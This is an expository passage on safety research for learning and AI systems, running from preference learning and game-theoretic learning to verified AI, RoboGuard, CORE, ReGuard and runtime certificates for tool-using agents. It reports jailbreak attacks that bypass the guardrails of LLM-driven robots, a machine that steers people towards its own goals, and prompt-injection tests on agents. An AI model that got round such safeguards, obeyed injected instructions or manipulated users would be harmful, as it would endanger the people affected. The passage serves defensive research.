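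The two projects appear to have developed in parallel. Christiano and colleagues do not cite Sadigh, and her thesis does not cite them. Both draw on earlier work on learning from preferences, including a 2012 method by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag. The choice rule is much older, and Christiano and colleagues trace it to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons and to Luce's model of choice. They do acknowledge one Berkeley idea, describing their method as an instance of the 2016 game underlying Fisac and colleagues' value-alignment paper.

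Developers later adapted Christiano's approach to train chatbots, so the similarity between the two 2017 papers is not evidence that chatbot training came from Sastry's group. Pappas has criticised this kind of alignment as a safeguard for robots.

Sadigh's later work tried to get more from each answer. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit of information. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method, DemPref, that combines comparisons with demonstrations, which are less accurate but more informative. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), by Joey Hejna and Sadigh, reuses data from earlier tasks. For example, a robot that has already learned about opening windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn about doors.

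She has also worked with language models. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Minae Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues used a language model to judge another system's behaviour against a short description of what the user wanted, so the user did not have to write a reward function. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Sadigh co-wrote, uses no human demonstrations. Its models play a game in which players try to identify a hidden impostor, and they earn reward for messages that move the other players towards the right answer.

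### People who teach on purpose

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot already knew what they wanted. But people working with a helper often act partly to make their intentions clear. Fisac and colleagues included this behaviour in their value-alignment game.

The robot assigns a probability to each aim the person might have. The person prefers actions with a high value Q, the best result the person and robot can expect from that point on. Q depends partly on what the robot will infer, so an action that corrects the robot's belief about the person's aim can be worth more than one that only advances the task. The probability that the person chooses an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Fisac and colleagues call such a person pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, meaning that it interprets each action as the choice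 of someone who knows the robot is watching.

The definition is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on the value. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last step, and at each step they find values and interpretations that agree with each other.

They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. In one case, a cook wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. The cook waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that the cook wants soup, since someone making salad would have added the spinach. A robot using the standard method does not make this inference, and the meal fails.

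With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pair made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the standard method. When the simulated cook made many more mistakes (β = 1), those rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent.

There were no human participants, and the simulated cook followed the same model that the robot assumed. The results therefore show how much a robot could gain if people behaved this way, but not whether they do. A person and a robot could also settle on different conventions. For example, pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either convention works only if both follow it.

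### Inferring what people will not do

A reward function can penalize an action, but a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Some rules should hold regardless of the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dexter Scobee and Sastry set out to infer such hard constraints from demonstrations.

Their method starts with a known reward function and looks for expected actions that people never take. For example, if a room has ten equally good routes across it and four cross a rug, the chance that twenty people choosing freely would all avoid the rug is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If all twenty do avoid it, a rule against stepping on the rug explains their behaviour far better than chance does.

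The algorithm adds one constraint at a time. It considers only constraints that no demonstration breaks, and picks the one that rules out the largest share of the behaviour the current model predicts. It stops when another constraint would explain little more. Scobee and Sastry tried it on artificial examples and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

A constraint learned this way could serve as a specification for the safety methods of the 1990s. It is less certain than one an engineer writes down, because people might avoid the rug for a reason missing from the reward function. A single careless step onto the rug, meanwhile, would stop the algorithm from finding the constraint.

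### When the person and the machine both learn

Ratliff's work with Sastry deals with players who have different aims and adjust to each other. In *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2016), Ratliff, Samuel Burden and Sastry gave conditions for recognising a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change in their own choice. Suppose one player chooses x to reduce a cost f₁(x, y), and the other chooses y to reduce f₂(x, y). A point is a local Nash equilibrium if

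∂f₁/∂x = 0, ∂f₂/∂y = 0, ∂²f₁/∂x² > 0 and ∂²f₂/∂y² > 0.

The first two conditions require each player's cost to be level in the direction that player controls. The other two require the level point to be the bottom of a valley, not the top of a hill.

Many learning algorithms use gradient descent, in which each player keeps moving in the direction that lowers their own cost. Eric Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry showed in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2020) that such players can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Take the costs

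f₁ = 1.5x² + 2xy and f₂ = −0.5y² − 2xy.

Gradient descent brings both players to x = 0, y = 0. With x fixed at 0, however, the second player's cost is −0.5y², so moving y away from 0 would lower it. Gradient descent still returns y to 0 because, when y drifts upwards, the first player lowers x, which pushes y back down.

Learners can also move away from a Nash equilibrium, as they almost always do when they start near the one at (0, 0) with f₁ = 0.5x² + 2xy and f₂ = 0.5y² + 2xy. If x is slightly too high and y slightly too low, each error makes the other grow. When two learning systems have stopped changing, an engineer cannot conclude that both are doing as well as they can.

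These results concern algorithms, and people may learn differently. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a number that the machine chose and did not show them. The machine had its own goal, which was neither the same as the person's nor directly opposed to it.

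In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent at seven different speeds. At the slowest, its number barely moved during a trial, and people's choices matched the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, the machine responded almost at once to the person's choices. People learned to take that response into account and reached the Stackelberg equilibrium with themselves as leader, which lowered their cost. Two players both using gradient descent would not have made this shift, because changing their speeds does not change the points where they can settle.

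In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule that set its number according to the person's action. It varied the rule slightly between paired trials, estimated how the person responded and chose the best rule for that response. People adapted too, and their behaviour moved towards an equilibrium in which each side's expectations about how the other responds are correct. This equilibrium also favoured the person at the machine's expense.

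In the third experiment, the machine changed how strongly its number depended on the person's action. It tried two strengths and moved towards the one that gave it the lower cost. After repeated adjustments, people were still making their best available choice under the machine's rule, but that choice now led to the machine's optimum, and people's costs had risen.

The third experiment strengthens the worry about manipulation, although the task was far simpler than driving and participants could not see what the machine was doing. The machine steered people without estimating their aims, whereas the car of 2016 needed a model of what drivers wanted. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that people could resist by reasoning about how the machine changes its rule, although the machine could then reason a step further. They conclude that algorithms may need limits when a machine's goals conflict with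 those of the people using it.

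## From 2016: verifying AI systems, language models and AI-driven robots

The safety proofs of the 1990s start from equations for how a vehicle moves. By 2016, experimental cars also relied on neural networks to interpret camera images, and nobody could write comparable equations for how a network would label a busy street. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what engineers would need in order to prove such systems correct. The computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a later version in July 2022.

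A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification, and checks whether the system meets the specification. If it doesn't, the tool usually produces a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the specification. Chip designers use such tools routinely, but Seshia and colleagues found every part of the procedure difficult for a self-driving car. Nobody can list everything a car may meet in rush-hour traffic, and a model that allows for too much produces many false alarms. A neural network is hard to model and may change as it learns. Most tools give only yes-or-no answers, whereas designers also want to know how robust a system is. Engineers have no established method for combining learned and ordinary components so that the whole system is correct from the start.

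The fifth difficulty is writing the specification. Suppose a car's camera feeds a neural network that labels objects, and the car brakes in response to the label "pedestrian". To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would have to define, for every possible grid of pixel values, whether it shows one. The definition would have to cover people in costume, people half hidden behind a van and people on posters. An engineer who could write it could use it to detect pedestrians directly, and would have little need to train a network.

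Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This rule does not mention the network, but an engineer can use it to work out which of the network's mistakes matter. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the network misses a pedestrian for half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes. That delay is harmless if the pedestrian was 80 metres away, but if the distance was 45 metres, the car is still moving at about 7 metres per second when it reaches the pedestrian.

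They made four other proposals. The car should monitor the assumptions about its surroundings that its safety depends on. Designers should represent learned components by simpler models that include their uncertainty. Automated tests should search for realistic scenes in which the car fails, and designers should use those scenes for further training. Engineers should combine checks at the design stage with checks on the road, including a simple, verified backup controller that can take over from the main one.

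Berkeley researchers later built tools for the automated search. The project site BerkeleyLearnVerify lists VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, and Scenic, a language for describing test scenes. A search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Seshia and colleagues did not expect complete proofs for self-driving cars, partly because no algorithm can decide in general whether a hybrid system, even a linear one, will reach a given state.

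### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Seshia later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which applies similar thinking to powerful AI in general. The proposal combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability would have to show that those systems are safe, much as operators of critical infrastructure must already meet strict standards.

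Critics doubt that anyone can write the model or the specification for the cases that matter. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which contributors to the proposal defend it, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. In one comment under the post, a reader calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. In another, a reader asks how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that leaves out nothing a person might do.

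Some critics also accused the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may include probabilities, so the aim is a known limit on risk. This answers the charge, but it does not solve the problem of modelling people. A calculated risk of one in a million does not cover ways of manipulating users that the model omits.

### From bounds on networks to rules for robots

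Pappas's group at the University of Pennsylvania worked on a more limited guarantee. In 2019, Mahyar Fazlyab, Alexander Robey, Pappas and colleagues published a way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 4 and noise changes an image by at most 0.1, each label's score moves by at most 0.4. If "pedestrian" leads the next label by 1 point, the noise cannot reverse their order, though the bound doesn't show that "pedestrian" is correct. Multiplying the largest magnification of each layer gives a valid but often very loose bound. The group's method gets a tighter one by analysing the layers together.

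Engineers then began using language models to plan robots' actions from plain-language instructions. Pappas's group showed that attackers could bypass these robots' safeguards. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called RoboGuard, which Pappas also worked on.

A designer first gives RoboGuard general rules and a description of what the robot can do. The researchers used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the regions it can reach and the objects in them. A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, turns the rules one by one into specifications for that scene. It writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or never.

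For example, if the map shows a chemical spill in region 2, the rule about hazardous areas becomes "never go to region 2". RoboGuard translates the robot's plan into the same language and checks it against the specifications using an automaton, a simple machine that processes the plan one action at a time. The robot carries out the plan if it passes. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the specifications.

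Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this second stage works whatever plan the robot's own language model proposes. The proof does not cover the specifications, because the model that writes them can miss things. In some tests, that model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

The test robot's planner used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each phrased in ten ways, in three simulated settings, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost every plain harmful request but complied in 92.3 per cent of trials under the strongest attack. RoboGuard cut that to 2.3 per cent. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks.

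On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. With so few requests, a system that fails 8 per cent of the time would still stop them all in about one test in twenty. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the second model raised the success rate of attacks in a simulated office building from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

### Finding the rules in a camera image

RoboGuard relies on a map and can fail if the map is wrong. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, February 2026), which Pappas also co-wrote, presents CORE, a system that starts without a map or site-specific rules.

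CORE uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to decide which parts of a camera image are safe. The model describes them with four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. For example, a wet-floor sign can make the area around it unsafe, and traffic cones in a row can close off the space between them. Another network finds the matching pixels, and CORE uses a depth camera to place them on a floor grid of 20-centimetre-wide cells. CORE adds a cell to the safe set if at least half the observations in it are safe.

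The control barrier function h is the robot's distance from the edge of this set, negative if the robot is outside. CORE sets α(h) = 0.25h, so a robot 2 metres from the edge can approach it at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and one 0.4 metres away at no more than 0.1. Distance alone did not work for the two cars, but it works here because CORE's model assumes that the robot can set its velocity directly. That is a reasonable approximation for a slow robot but not for a car on a motorway.

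The safety argument also assumes that a new image never changes the robot's current position from safe to unsafe, so the robot must detect each hazard before entering it. The vision-language model took about 4 seconds to process an image, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels about 4 metres in that time.

Because the model's hazard detection can fail, the researchers used its measured error rates to derive a guarantee that at least 90 per cent of trips would be safe. The guarantee holds only if their estimate of how well the model detects hazards is right for the places the robot visits.

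They ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's usual controller steered it towards somewhere unsafe, such as an area behind cones. CORE prevented the violation in 28 of those 30 trials, and in the other two the model detected the hazard too late. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none, and one with rules written in advance prevented five. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe trials.

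Robey, Pappas and colleagues made the general case for such defences in *Science Robotics* in April 2026. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they argue that the alignment methods developed for chatbots are not enough for robots. A chatbot can treat some requests as harmful in any setting, but a robot must judge an action by its setting. For example, it can pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

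They propose three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's operation, and training data that includes information about safety. RoboGuard and CORE are examples of safety checks. The RoboGuard results support using such checks, because the planner's own training stopped nearly all plain requests but few of the strongest attacks.

### Conversation as a feedback loop

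A chatbot can also contribute to physical harm when a person acts on its advice. In *Human–AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests microwaving it in a bowl. A filter that checks only for harmful content would let this through, but the child might use a metal bowl. A safer reply would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a feedback loop, in which each reply affects what the person does, which in turn affects what the AI should say next. The state z is the AI's internal representation of the interaction. The AI's replies are the controls, and the person's responses take the place of the disturbance. What the person wants belongs in the reward function. What the person needs, such as not getting hurt, is a constraint that must hold throughout the conversation. As with the cars, the value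 of a state is the worst future margin:

V(z) = max over the AI's policies of min over the person's responses of min over time of l(z).

If the model allowed for anything the person might do, hardly any reply would count as safe, so the designer must limit the human actions it considers. One option is to assume that people will not knowingly hurt themselves. Under that assumption, a child told only to "use a bowl" might pick a metal one, but a child who knows that metal is dangerous will not. The safety filter lets a reply through only if a fallback policy could still keep the person safe afterwards.

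Bajcsy and Fisac's work connects directly to that of the 1990s. They cite Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry's 2000 paper for the value function, along with a 2004 paper by Lygeros and the work of Mitchell and colleagues.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees only that the AI avoids states it recognises as failures. If the AI does not know that metal is dangerous in a microwave, the child can start a fire even though the theorem holds. They suggest that language models could supply this kind of common sense, and offer a few exchanges with GPT-4 as anecdotal evidence.

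### Building and testing the filter

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a filter of this kind, ReGuard, with Bajcsy and Fisac as joint advisers. Most safeguards for language models block outputs that seem dangerous, but if a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output can cause a crash. ReGuard learns when to step in and what to do instead.

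ReGuard is a small language model that receives a text description of the situation and learns by trial and error in a simulator. Instead of adding up rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, it estimates the worst margin ahead. Leaving out the averaging over chance events, the equation is

V(z) = max over a of min{l(s′), V(z′)}.

Here a is the next action, s′ is the state of the world after it, and z′ is the model's new representation.

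In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs when it did all the steering. A version with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5 per cent. In a shopping task with a $50 limit, ReGuard stayed within budget from seven of eight starting points, the same number as GPT-4o without extra training.

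In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test covered when it spoke and how it phrased the advice, but not whether it could work out what to do. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, 46.5 per cent of runs failed even with ReGuard advising at every step.

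In the driving test, ReGuard's monitor detected only 56 per cent of the cases in which its recovery policy was going to fail. Its errors therefore tend to make the unsafe region too small, while those in Mitchell and colleagues' calculation tend to make it too large.

In these tests, the simulator determined what counted as failure, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A system that had to learn both the state and the failure set would need a much broader proof, showing that its internal representation retains the facts that matter (such as what the bowl is made of), that the learned failure set includes every real harm, and that the monitor never overestimates the chance of recovery. Pandya and colleagues prove none of this. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem assumes an accurate monitor and does not prove the other two conditions.

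Writing the failure set by hand may not be possible either. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (September 2026), Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, including Bajcsy, point out that a household robot must know not to leave a blanket on a space heater or give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely hard to define a state that captures both the physical scene and what the objects in it mean.

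### Certificates for agents that use tools

For AI agents that act through software, Baheri and Wei avoid learning either one in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (October 2026). An engineer defines which outcomes are harmful and chooses a short list of true-or-false facts to serve as the state, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the task. The method then uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how each action changes the state.

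The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, like the 2008 probability method of Abate, Sastry and colleagues, but it assumes that the agent always chooses the most dangerous action the filter permits. It also uses the most harmful probabilities consistent with the logs. The limit on risk applies to any language model behind the filter, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation. In a small artificial grid with known probabilities, the certified limit was 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent.

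Baheri and Wei also tested seven controllers, six of them built on language models, in a simulated file system where some episodes included hidden malicious instructions. The worst controller caused harm in 84.7 per cent of episodes without the filter, and none caused harm in 1,050 episodes with it. The guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When the researchers removed the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected the omission in four of the seven cases it could check, so passing the test does not prove that a list of facts is complete.

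Baheri works at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Wei at George Washington University, so interest in such filters extends beyond the groups led by Sastry's former students and their students. Baheri and Wei cite the 2017 survey of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability that Tomlin co-wrote, but they do not use that method because it needs a model of the system's dynamics. They consider the closest earlier work to be shielding, which restricts a decision-maker to actions that meet a safety requirement.
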